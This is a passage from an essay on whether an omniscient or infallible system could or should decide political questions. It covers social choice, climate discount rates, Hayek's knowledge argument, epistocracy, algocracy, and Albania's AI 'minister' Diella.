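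That depends on luck, though. Sen points out that majority voting tends to be inconsistent when people are dividing something and care only about their own shares. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have £100 to divide and start with a split of 50, 50 and 0. Ann and Cara both prefer 60, 0 and 40. Ben and Cara then prefer 0, 40 and 60, and Ann and Ben prefer to go back to the first split. Much of economic policy involves dividing things, so a government that relied on voting would often meet such cycles even if it knew everyone's preferences perfectly.

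Sen's solution is to give the rule more information. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one policy to another doesn't help unless we can also compare people. But if we can say who is better off than whom, even without saying by how much, some rules meet all of Arrow's requirements and also take inequality into account. One of them favours the worst-off. If we can also compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, we can use the rule that favours the largest total welfare.

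A government that learned everything about its citizens' welfare would therefore go from having no acceptable rule to having several, which would still give different results for B and C. Sen describes how theorists add conditions until only one rule is left. Those conditions would be value judgements too.

### Damage in a hundred years

Climate policy raises the same problem between generations. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage later, so economists use a discount rate to convert future damage into an equivalent amount today. Kelleher says in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* that a small change in this rate can determine whether economists recommend slow cuts or immediate and costly ones.

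A common formula for the rate comes from the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ (delta) is impatience, the rate at which we give less weight to people's welfare just because it comes later. *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) is the weight on inequality. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

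In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for deep and urgent cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus had long recommended starting with modest cuts and increasing them. The table shows the results of using Stern's values, those Nordhaus later used, and mixtures of the two, assuming growth of 1.3 per cent a year in every row.

| Values | δ | η | *r* | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
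|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern's impatience, Nordhaus's weight on inequality | 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Nordhaus's impatience, Stern's weight on inequality | 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $18,000 |

Stern's values give the damage about fourteen times as much weight as Nordhaus's do, and their differences over impatience and inequality contribute about equally to this gap. With this growth, people in a century will be about 3.6 times as rich as people today, so caring more about inequality means doing less for them, although it usually means doing more for the people one is trying to help.

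The system could tell both men what *g*, the growth rate of consumption, will be, but they would agree on the discount rate only if consumption were going to fall by 1.4 per cent a year, leaving people in a century with about a quarter of what we have. Both sets of values would then give a rate of −1.3 per cent.

Some of the disagreement about impatience is also factual. Stern thought the only good reason to discount future welfare was that humanity might become extinct first, so he chose a rate of 0.1 per cent instead of zero. The system knows whether and when that will happen. But *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* objects that Stern ignored a tradition, going back to Hume, that allows people to care more about those close to them. On that view, someone could be certain that humanity will survive and still reasonably give less weight to strangers in 2200 than to her own children.

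In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus tests Stern's assumptions with an example in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate that will cost the world 0.01 per cent of its output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth spending about $7 trillion today, or 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, to remove it, which Nordhaus finds absurd.

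Many people will agree with him, but their reaction is a moral judgement about a case. Stern could reply that the loss goes on for ever while the payment happens once. The example does show how facts can help people choose a rate. Few of us have a firm opinion about whether δ should be 0.1 or 1.5 per cent until we learn what each would commit us to. The system could work out the consequences of every rate, and people could then reject those whose consequences they found unacceptable, though they might not all reject the same ones.

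### Taking the rate from the market

Nordhaus wants a discount rate consistent with what investors earn in real markets. The best argument for this is that a government has other ways to help future people. If investments earn 4.1 per cent a year, $18,000 invested today will grow to $1 million in a century, enough to pay for the damage. The $249,000 that Stern would be willing to spend on preventing the damage would grow to nearly $14 million, which future people might reasonably prefer to prevention.

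Future people will get the money only if someone sets up the fund and every government for a hundred years leaves it alone. Money may also be a poor substitute for a drowned city or an extinct species. The system could predict whether the fund would survive and whether its money would go to the people flooded out of their homes. If it predicted otherwise, the argument would be much weaker.

Economists also use market rates because they want to follow society's view of the future instead of imposing their own. Baum (2009) argues in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates* that they can't avoid imposing their values, because they have to decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them. Taking the rate from markets leaves out everyone not yet born, treats what people do with their savings as their opinion about future generations, and combines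 those opinions by "one dollar, one vote".

*Discounting Nordhaus* makes a narrower version of the last point. It uses a growth theory in which saving by the owners of capital determines the rate of return, so a planner who took her preferences from that rate would be adopting the owners' preferences.

The market rate may still be the right one. A government might use it because it distrusts its own moral opinions, or because citizens would vote out anyone who asked them to save much more than they choose to. But the government would still be making a choice, and Nordhaus accepts that other ethical positions are possible. For example, each generation might have a duty to leave as much capital as it inherited, or to make the poorest generation as well off as possible.

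### What economists and philosophers recommend

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting which discount rate a government should use for very long-term projects. The 185 who gave figures recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. More than three quarters would accept 2 per cent, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

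That is more agreement than the argument between Stern and Nordhaus would suggest. The remaining differences still matter, since $1 million of damage in a century counts for about $370,000 today at 1 per cent and only $52,000 at 3 per cent. The economists' most common figure for impatience was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent and one chose 8 per cent. Those who thought ethics should determine the rate tended to recommend lower rates than those who preferred market returns. Drupp and colleagues estimate a difference of about two percentage points between the two extremes.

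In a later survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. They found 46 who had written about discounting, of whom 29 replied and only 15 gave any figures. The philosophers' median recommended rate was 2.4 per cent, not significantly different from the economists'. The two groups' forecasts of growth and interest rates did not differ significantly either.

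The philosophers' median rate of impatience was lower than the economists', at only 0.075 per cent, but they gave more weight to inequality, with a median of 1.25 compared with 1, which raised their discount rate. With growth of 1.3 per cent, the philosophers' medians give a discount rate of about 1.7 per cent and the economists' 1.8 per cent. When Nesje and colleagues put both sets of medians into a model of the climate and the economy, each set led to warming of about 1.4 degrees by 2100.

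A government could act on this agreement whatever the reasons for it, but the agreement depends on economic growth. If growth stopped, the discount rates would be 0.075 per cent by the philosophers' values and 0.5 per cent by the economists', and $1 million of damage a century from now would count as about $928,000 and $607,000 respectively. The survey also included so few philosophers that it could have missed real differences. Even so, it suggests that experts can have similar expectations about the economy and still disagree about how much the future matters.

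### How much political disagreement is about facts

In a 1953 essay, the American economist Milton Friedman argued that disinterested citizens in Western countries disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, rather than because their values differ. His example was the minimum wage. Both sides want poor workers to earn enough to live on. Supporters think a legal minimum will achieve this, while opponents think it will put some of those workers out of a job. If the system showed which prediction was correct, many of them should agree.

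Agreement on a goal can also turn a political question into a technical one. Since 1997 the British government has set a target for inflation and left a committee at the Bank of England to choose the interest rate that will meet it. The members mostly argue about what will happen to prices. But they also have to decide how quickly to bring inflation down, and a faster fall may put more people out of work. Weber would have wanted a minister to make that choice.

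In the 1990s Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba tested something close to Friedman's claim. They asked specialists at 40 American universities about economic policies, the relevant facts (such as how strongly people respond to taxes) and their own values. The economists' opinions on policy were more closely related to their values than to their estimates of the facts. This counts against Friedman, although the survey is probably better evidence about the policies experts still argue about than about those they have settled.

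Ordinary citizens know less than experts, so facts might make more difference to them. In 2015 Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues published experiments in which they gave thousands of Americans information about inequality and taxes. The information made people more worried about inequality but hardly changed their opinions on most policies. The exception was the tax on inherited estates, which roughly twice as many people supported when they learned how few families pay it.

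Immigration seems to be different. Americans tend to greatly overestimate the size of the immigrant population. In seven survey experiments that Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported in 2019, people who received the correct figure gave more accurate estimates afterwards, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed.

These results are consistent if a fact changes someone's opinion only when the opinion depended on it. Many people apparently opposed the estate tax because they thought it fell on ordinary families. People who opposed immigration may have done so because of concerns about wages, crime or national culture rather than the number of immigrants.

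Longer exposure to facts and arguments can have larger effects. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters received briefing papers, met in small mixed groups and questioned experts. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats ended up closer together.

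We can't tell how much of this came from information and how much from spending a weekend in polite discussion with opponents. None of these experiments came close to providing the complete record, either. The results make it likely that people with the complete record would agree about many more policies than they do now, but the surveys of economists and philosophers make it unlikely that they would agree about all of them.

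### Hayek's objection

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that a planner could ever have complete information. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he accepted that if someone knew all the available resources and had a settled ranking of what people wanted, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but he thought no society was ever in that position.

The knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent knows which steamer is leaving half empty this week, but by the time he has reported it to a ministry, the steamer has gone. Hayek argued that prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and factories all over the world use less of it, though few of their managers have heard of the mine.

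Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. A joiner may know that a plank will warp but be unable to say how she can tell.

The thought experiment removes most of these difficulties by assumption. The system knows immediately when anything changes on any steamer or in any mine. It may lack the joiner's skill, but it knows the plank's grain and dampness, so it can predict that the plank will warp and that she will reject it.

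Other facts don't seem to exist until people make choices. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek called competition a discovery procedure, because nobody knows which products people will want, or how cheaply firms can make them, until firms try. In 1982, the American economist James Buchanan went further and argued that even an omniscient designer couldn't work out in advance what a market would produce, because traders don't know what they will choose until they face the choice. He admitted that this argument assumes free will. If people's choices follow from their brains and circumstances, the system could predict them.

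Even then, people's preferences would depend partly on the plan. Suppose a government can build a city around cars or trams. People who grow up there will mostly like whichever one it chooses. The system can forecast the preferences each plan would produce, but the government can't simply give the citizens what they want, because its decision will affect what they want.

Hayek also had an objection that doesn't depend on ignorance. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that planning a whole economy would require a complete ethical code that ranked every human need against every other, and that nobody has such a code. He later granted a settled ranking for the sake of argument, but the three-citizen country doesn't have one. A market doesn't need such a ranking, because people pursue their own goals with their own money. But it has its own aggregation rule, which Baum describes as "one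 dollar, one vote", so someone who owns nothing has no influence on what it produces.

### AI and planning

Each generation of computers has revived this argument. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could now solve the equations of a planned economy in under a second. Hayek's followers replied that the difficulty had always been getting the numbers to put into the equations, not solving them. AI has weakened that reply, because machines can now learn from conversations, camera footage and records of how skilled people work.

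In "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can record knowledge that used to exist only in workers' heads and process far more of it than any manager could, and both changes favour central control. The paper is mainly about companies, so its argument suggests larger firms and more powerful owners rather than government planning of the whole economy.

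Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" the same year. He imagines AI agents that use information about their users' preferences to bargain for them. Neighbours could then easily negotiate an end to a noise dispute instead of relying on one rule for the whole city. This would use local knowledge without collecting it in one place, as Hayek wanted. Each person's outcome would still depend on the rights and money they started with.

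Neither proposal supplies the ranking that Hayek said a planner would need. In the AI Economist, an earlier project at the software company Salesforce, the researchers chose the ranking themselves. They trained a program to design taxes for a simulated economy and scored its results by multiplying a measure of equality by a measure of output. By that score, the program found better taxes than standard formulas did.

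In two 2025 essays for the *New Left Review*, the historian Aaron Benanav proposed an economy that pursues several goals at once, such as efficiency, a healthy environment and good working conditions, without converting them into profit or any other common measure. People would use computers to compare possible plans, then choose among them democratically.

Later that year, the writer Evgeny Morozov objected in "Socialism After AI" that people don't come to a new technology with settled values, because they find out what they want from it partly by using it. If he is right, citizens voting on Benanav's plans would be in the same position as the government choosing between cars and trams. They could learn from the system how satisfied they would be under each plan, but they would be judging by values that the plan itself had helped to form.

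## Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

Suppose somebody removes these difficulties by giving the system correct moral premises, including the right aggregation rule if there is one, so that it answers every political question correctly. If a city is running out of water, the system might answer that 300 people should leave a valley so that engineers can build a reservoir there. By assumption, it is right about the facts and about what is fair, but the residents can still ask what entitles it to make them leave.

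Plato thought that people with this sort of knowledge ought to rule. In the *Republic*, he compares a democratic city to a ship. The shipowner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seamanship. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has ever learned how. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They admire whoever is best at manipulating the owner, and they call the one real navigator a useless stargazer because he studies the sky and the winds.

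The British philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers normally choose which port to sail to. This is a good objection to a ruler who knows only the complete record, but Plato's rulers know more. They spend ten years on mathematics, five on philosophical argument and fifteen in junior offices, and at fifty the best of them come to know the Form of the Good. Plato would say that they know both where the ship ought to go and how to get there. If the system has correct moral premises, it can also determine where the ship ought to go.

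### Experts and bosses

*Estlund on Epistocracy* gives three premises for the modern form of Plato's argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and if both are so, the elite should rule. Many democrats reject the first premise because they think politics is a matter of taste, or the second because they think political knowledge is spread evenly. Neither reply works against a system that is assumed to have the right answers.

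The American philosopher David Estlund rejects the third premise. His *Democratic Authority* (2008) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. A government has legitimacy if the way it reaches its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. So if the system has authority, the residents have a duty to leave because it told them to, and if it has legitimacy, the police may remove them. Estlund calls inferring authority or legitimacy from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients can consent to a doctor's treatment, but most people have never consented to their government.

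Estlund requires a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept, not actual consent. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but a mistaken view can still qualify. Estlund thinks that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that Catholics could force atheists to obey laws justified only by Catholic doctrine.

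Some critics reply that only true objections should count, so a mistaken atheist's objection shouldn't block a correct pope. Estlund answers that there is also a truth about what makes coercion justifiable, and that it may require rulers to satisfy people who are wrong about other things. This answer makes his position consistent but doesn't prove it correct. He also gives no full list of disqualified views, so it can be hard to tell whether a particular objector counts.

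In an exchange on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied the requirement to a proposal for giving economists or college graduates extra votes. He said the proposal fails if some citizens could reasonably doubt these groups' judgement, whether or not he doubts it himself.

The residents of the valley might be in this position. If the system had forecast every flood and harvest correctly for fifty years, they could not reasonably doubt its forecast of the water supply. But it has also judged that the city's need outweighs the loss of 300 homes, and nobody can test that judgement by waiting. The residents could reasonably doubt it even though it is true, so under Estlund's requirement they could use the system as an adviser without accepting it as a ruler.

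His argument depends on that doubt, because no reasonable objection on this ground would remain if everyone could see that the system was never wrong about morality either. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, also says that a person who would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority is bound by it as if she had consented. For example, he thinks people in a country with no courts would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system. They might be equally wrong to refuse a ruler they all knew to be infallible, so Estlund's theory might not reject such a ruler, though it would reject one whose infallibility was secret.

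*Authority and Expertise* argues against epistocracy without relying on Estlund's requirement. On this view, an expert's authority is justified only if it remedies the failings of the people who obey, and only if obeying doesn't leave them with very similar problems. Someone who can't tell a good water policy from a bad one may be no better at telling a real expert from a fraud. An infallible system would help this person only if she could reliably recognise it.

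### The right not to have incompetent rulers

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the American philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) defends a moderate form of epistocracy by starting from the people who shouldn't rule. He imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant were guilty. Similarly, a doctor who lets a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading letters in alphabet soup has wronged his patient, even if it turns out to be the right drug.

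Brennan concludes that people have a right not to lose their life, liberty or property through decisions that others make incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. Voters can cause wars and recessions, so he applies this principle to them and suggests that citizens should have to pass an exam to vote.

Estlund's requirement seems to rule out making voters pass an exam, because reasonable people could object to any exam. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates may vote well by copying her clever sister, and the people who pass may share some hidden prejudice that makes their decisions worse. Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that an exam would be unjust, but compares it to the voting age, which excludes some seventeen-year-olds who would vote well. He thinks letting everyone vote is a worse injustice, more like enforcing the verdicts of juries we know to be incompetent.

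The comparison with the voting age is doubtful. Everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, but an exam could exclude some people for life. Whoever writes the questions can also influence who passes. Southern American states used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Brennan replies that anyone willing to study could qualify. He admits that governments might abuse the exam, and suggests trying it first in a single American state.

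The infallible system would satisfy Brennan's principle, since it always reasons well, but this gives it no right to rule. Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy by claiming only that incompetent people should not be bosses, and he says this leaves open whether there should be any bosses at all. His principle also sets a minimum standard. If the country's voters already meet it, the principle gives them no reason to hand power to a better judge, and they would need an argument about results instead.

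### Results and procedures

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher says that pure instrumentalists judge the legitimacy of a way of making decisions only by its consequences, while pure proceduralists judge it only by features such as fairness and whether the people affected can take part. Danaher combines the two views because he thinks that judging by results alone might justify mistreating witnesses to get accurate evidence, and judging by procedure alone might justify a respectful process that reliably ended in disaster.

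Estlund objects to judging procedures by fairness alone. A coin toss gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero, and it costs much less than an election. Few people would accept a government that chose its laws this way, and Estlund thinks this is partly because we expect voters to do better than a coin.

Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. If a properly conducted jury convicts an innocent man, the jailer still has a duty not to release him. The verdict creates this duty partly because trials tend to find the truth, but a jury's mistake doesn't by itself remove the duty. Estlund thinks that, within limits, even unjust democratic laws can bind people in the same way.

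An infallible system would change the jailer's position. If everyone accepted that the system knew who had fired the gun, it would be hard to justify leaving that question to a jury. Citizens might still want a jury to decide how blameworthy the man was, if reasonable people doubted the system's moral judgement. Estlund says that democracy has to be the most accurate only among the procedures that qualified people could accept. A system that everyone could trust about facts might therefore take over part of the work of government and leave the rest to citizens.

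Instrumentalists have to consider what letting the system take over everything would do to people, even though their view seems to require it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill, who wanted educated people to have extra votes, imagined a good despot of superhuman ability managing a whole country's affairs. He thought the people would become passive and stop thinking about public questions, because their thoughts would make no difference. If Mill was right, the system might conclude that the valley's residents should negotiate with the city themselves, even though they would reach a slightly worse agreement.

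The system is assumed to answer every political question correctly, including the question of who should decide. If it answers that the residents should decide, its reliability is an argument against its ruling them. If it answers that it should decide, then it should. But that answer is true for some reason other than the system's having given it, and the residents could ask for that reason.

### A ruler with nothing to gain

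Plato thought the best-governed city would be the one whose rulers were least eager to rule. He expected even philosophers to need protection from temptation, so he gave his rulers no private property and no families of their own. The fully informed system needs no such restrictions, because it has no relatives who want the reservoir contract and no election to lose.

We bar judges from cases in which they have an interest, but we also expect them to care about judging well. The system has no stake in the result, which looks like an advantage, but it doesn't care about judging well either. Only its design can keep it answering correctly, and whoever can alter the design has a great deal to gain by doing so.

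Semler argued that a robot without feelings could be a moral agent, but she doesn't conclude that it should take any decision a person could take. If two human doctors are equally good at medicine and at moral judgement, we have no reason to prefer either. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, denies that we should be similarly indifferent between a human and an equally competent machine. She argues that preferring the human isn't mere prejudice, though she doesn't think that humans necessarily decide better.

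She points to two differences between human decision-makers and machines without consciousness. Humans matter morally themselves, so others can wrong them, and they feel emotions, while such a machine has at most something that works like emotion. She thinks these differences matter when a decision depends on a relationship or certain forms of responsibility, and that they are grounds for requiring humans to make some decisions.

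A minister who orders people out of a valley can be held responsible for her decision. The residents can confront her and vote against her, and a court can send her to prison if she took a bribe. She also has to live under the laws she helps to make. The system could face the same angry residents through a screen, but it would lose nothing by doing so. People lose their homes even when the plan is justified, and many would want the person responsible to feel how serious that loss is. Responsibility may therefore matter even if a ruler is infallible and has no mistakes to answer for.

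The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave a practical reason for wanting this. He argued that only politicians who are reluctant to do unpleasant things when they are necessary are likely to avoid doing them when they are not. This is a good reason to want reluctant humans in office, but it doesn't apply to a ruler that never makes unnecessary demands. Any remaining objection to such a ruler's lack of feeling must be about how it treats the residents rather than what it will decide.

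A country could keep a human responsible by requiring a minister to approve each of the system's decisions. But she would be responsible in name only if she approved everything, and wrong whenever she refused, since the system is assumed to be always right. Her power to refuse makes more sense in the real world, where no system is infallible and she might catch an error. Semler also considers corporations, which feel nothing either. We let companies make important decisions, but people run them, and a court can question a director about what she knew.

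### Rule that citizens can't follow

Danaher worries more about whether anyone can understand a ruling system than about what it feels. He uses "algocracy" for government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people can do about those decisions. The degree of human involvement may vary. A tax office might have a program pick out suspected cheats only when an official asks, let it issue summonses by itself while an official watches, or leave everything to it.

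He illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. Workers used to keep books with books and furniture with furniture. An algorithm now puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode, so toys may sit beside saucepans. This wastes less space, but no worker can find anything without directions from a computer. Danaher fears that government could come to work in the same way. His argument has two premises:

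1. Legitimate ways of making decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. In his view, taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses, though not every detail, even if they know it is good at finding cheats.

The fully informed system could explain its decisions better than most governments can, and answer every question a resident had in words she would understand. But if its decision about the valley rested on ten million facts, she could follow only a summary, and she couldn't check whether the summary left out something that would have changed her mind.

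Danaher considers several remedies, including human review of automated decisions. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions based only on automated processing, and the regulation that replaced it in 2018 kept a similar right. Danaher doubts that human review solves the problem, because reviewers may not understand the system either. If a few specialists do, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back epistocracy. He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to interpret the government's algorithms, but most people would need others to build their assistants, and they might end up obeying the assistant instead of the government.

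Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms. They can find tax evasion that officials miss, and he cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions may protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher adds that programmers can build their own biases into a system. He thinks governments face a trade-off between results and procedure, which people who care about only one of them will overlook.

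*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity isn't enough to make a government illegitimate. Secret government is wrong because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own duties to the public, but algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. The paper concludes that standards for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, and that opponents of government by algorithm need a different argument. One could draw the opposite lesson. If an algorithm can't owe the residents an explanation, giving it power means they can't demand one from it as they could from a minister, though the officials who chose to use it would still owe them one.

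### Diella and other cases

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system the title of a ruler. The system, Diella, began in 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. The country's information society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet as a minister. Rama planned for Diella to manage and award all public contracts and make them "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, which adds that the government gave no details of how humans would supervise it.

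Rama's case for Diella rested on its lack of interests. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes his remarks to the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals, and that fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins". But people who do have such ties still had to build Diella and decide what it would do. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (January 2026) called it a smokescreen for diverting public money. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by Diella's first anniversary, the agency that had developed it was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. The allegation is unproven and is against the agency, but if it is true, Diella's lack of interests did not keep its developers from corruption.

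Diella has also led to a lawsuit by the actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice it uses. Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* explains that she had agreed to let the government use them for the website's assistant, under a contract that ended in December 2025. She says she never agreed to play a minister, and wants a million euros in damages. Ta Nea reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but allowed the case to go ahead. Bisha is suing Rama and his government because Diella has no money and can't appear in court.

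It is unclear how many contracts, if any, Diella has decided by itself. The decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human holds the legal responsibility. Rama was still defending the project at the United Nations in September 2026, where he said that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

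Other governments have given AI systems more modest positions. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund said it had given another a vote on its board. The system does not control the board, because the human directors can outvote it.

Simpler programs have made decisions with more effect on ordinary people. Danaher mentions a facial recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences. One driver, John Gass, lost his in 2011 because he looked like someone else, and had to prove who he was to get it back. In the 2010s, the Australian government used a program that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to work out whether they had received too much welfare. The government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had earned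 most of their income in a few months. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal. Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the government made people disprove the debts themselves.

Surveys suggest many people would accept some role for AI in government. In 2021 IE University in Madrid reported that 51 per cent of the Europeans it surveyed favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Two thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while 69 per cent of people in Britain opposed it. In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany about different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Participants rated the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with a computer as under the existing arrangement, but they rated democratic participation lower. They tended to see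 a computer deciding alone as illegitimate.

Both surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, and opinions may have changed since. People may also answer differently when the choice is real. In 2024 a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot make his decisions, and won about 3 per cent of the vote. Even a large majority in favour of the machine wouldn't satisfy Estlund, because he requires a justification that reasonable people who voted against it could also accept.
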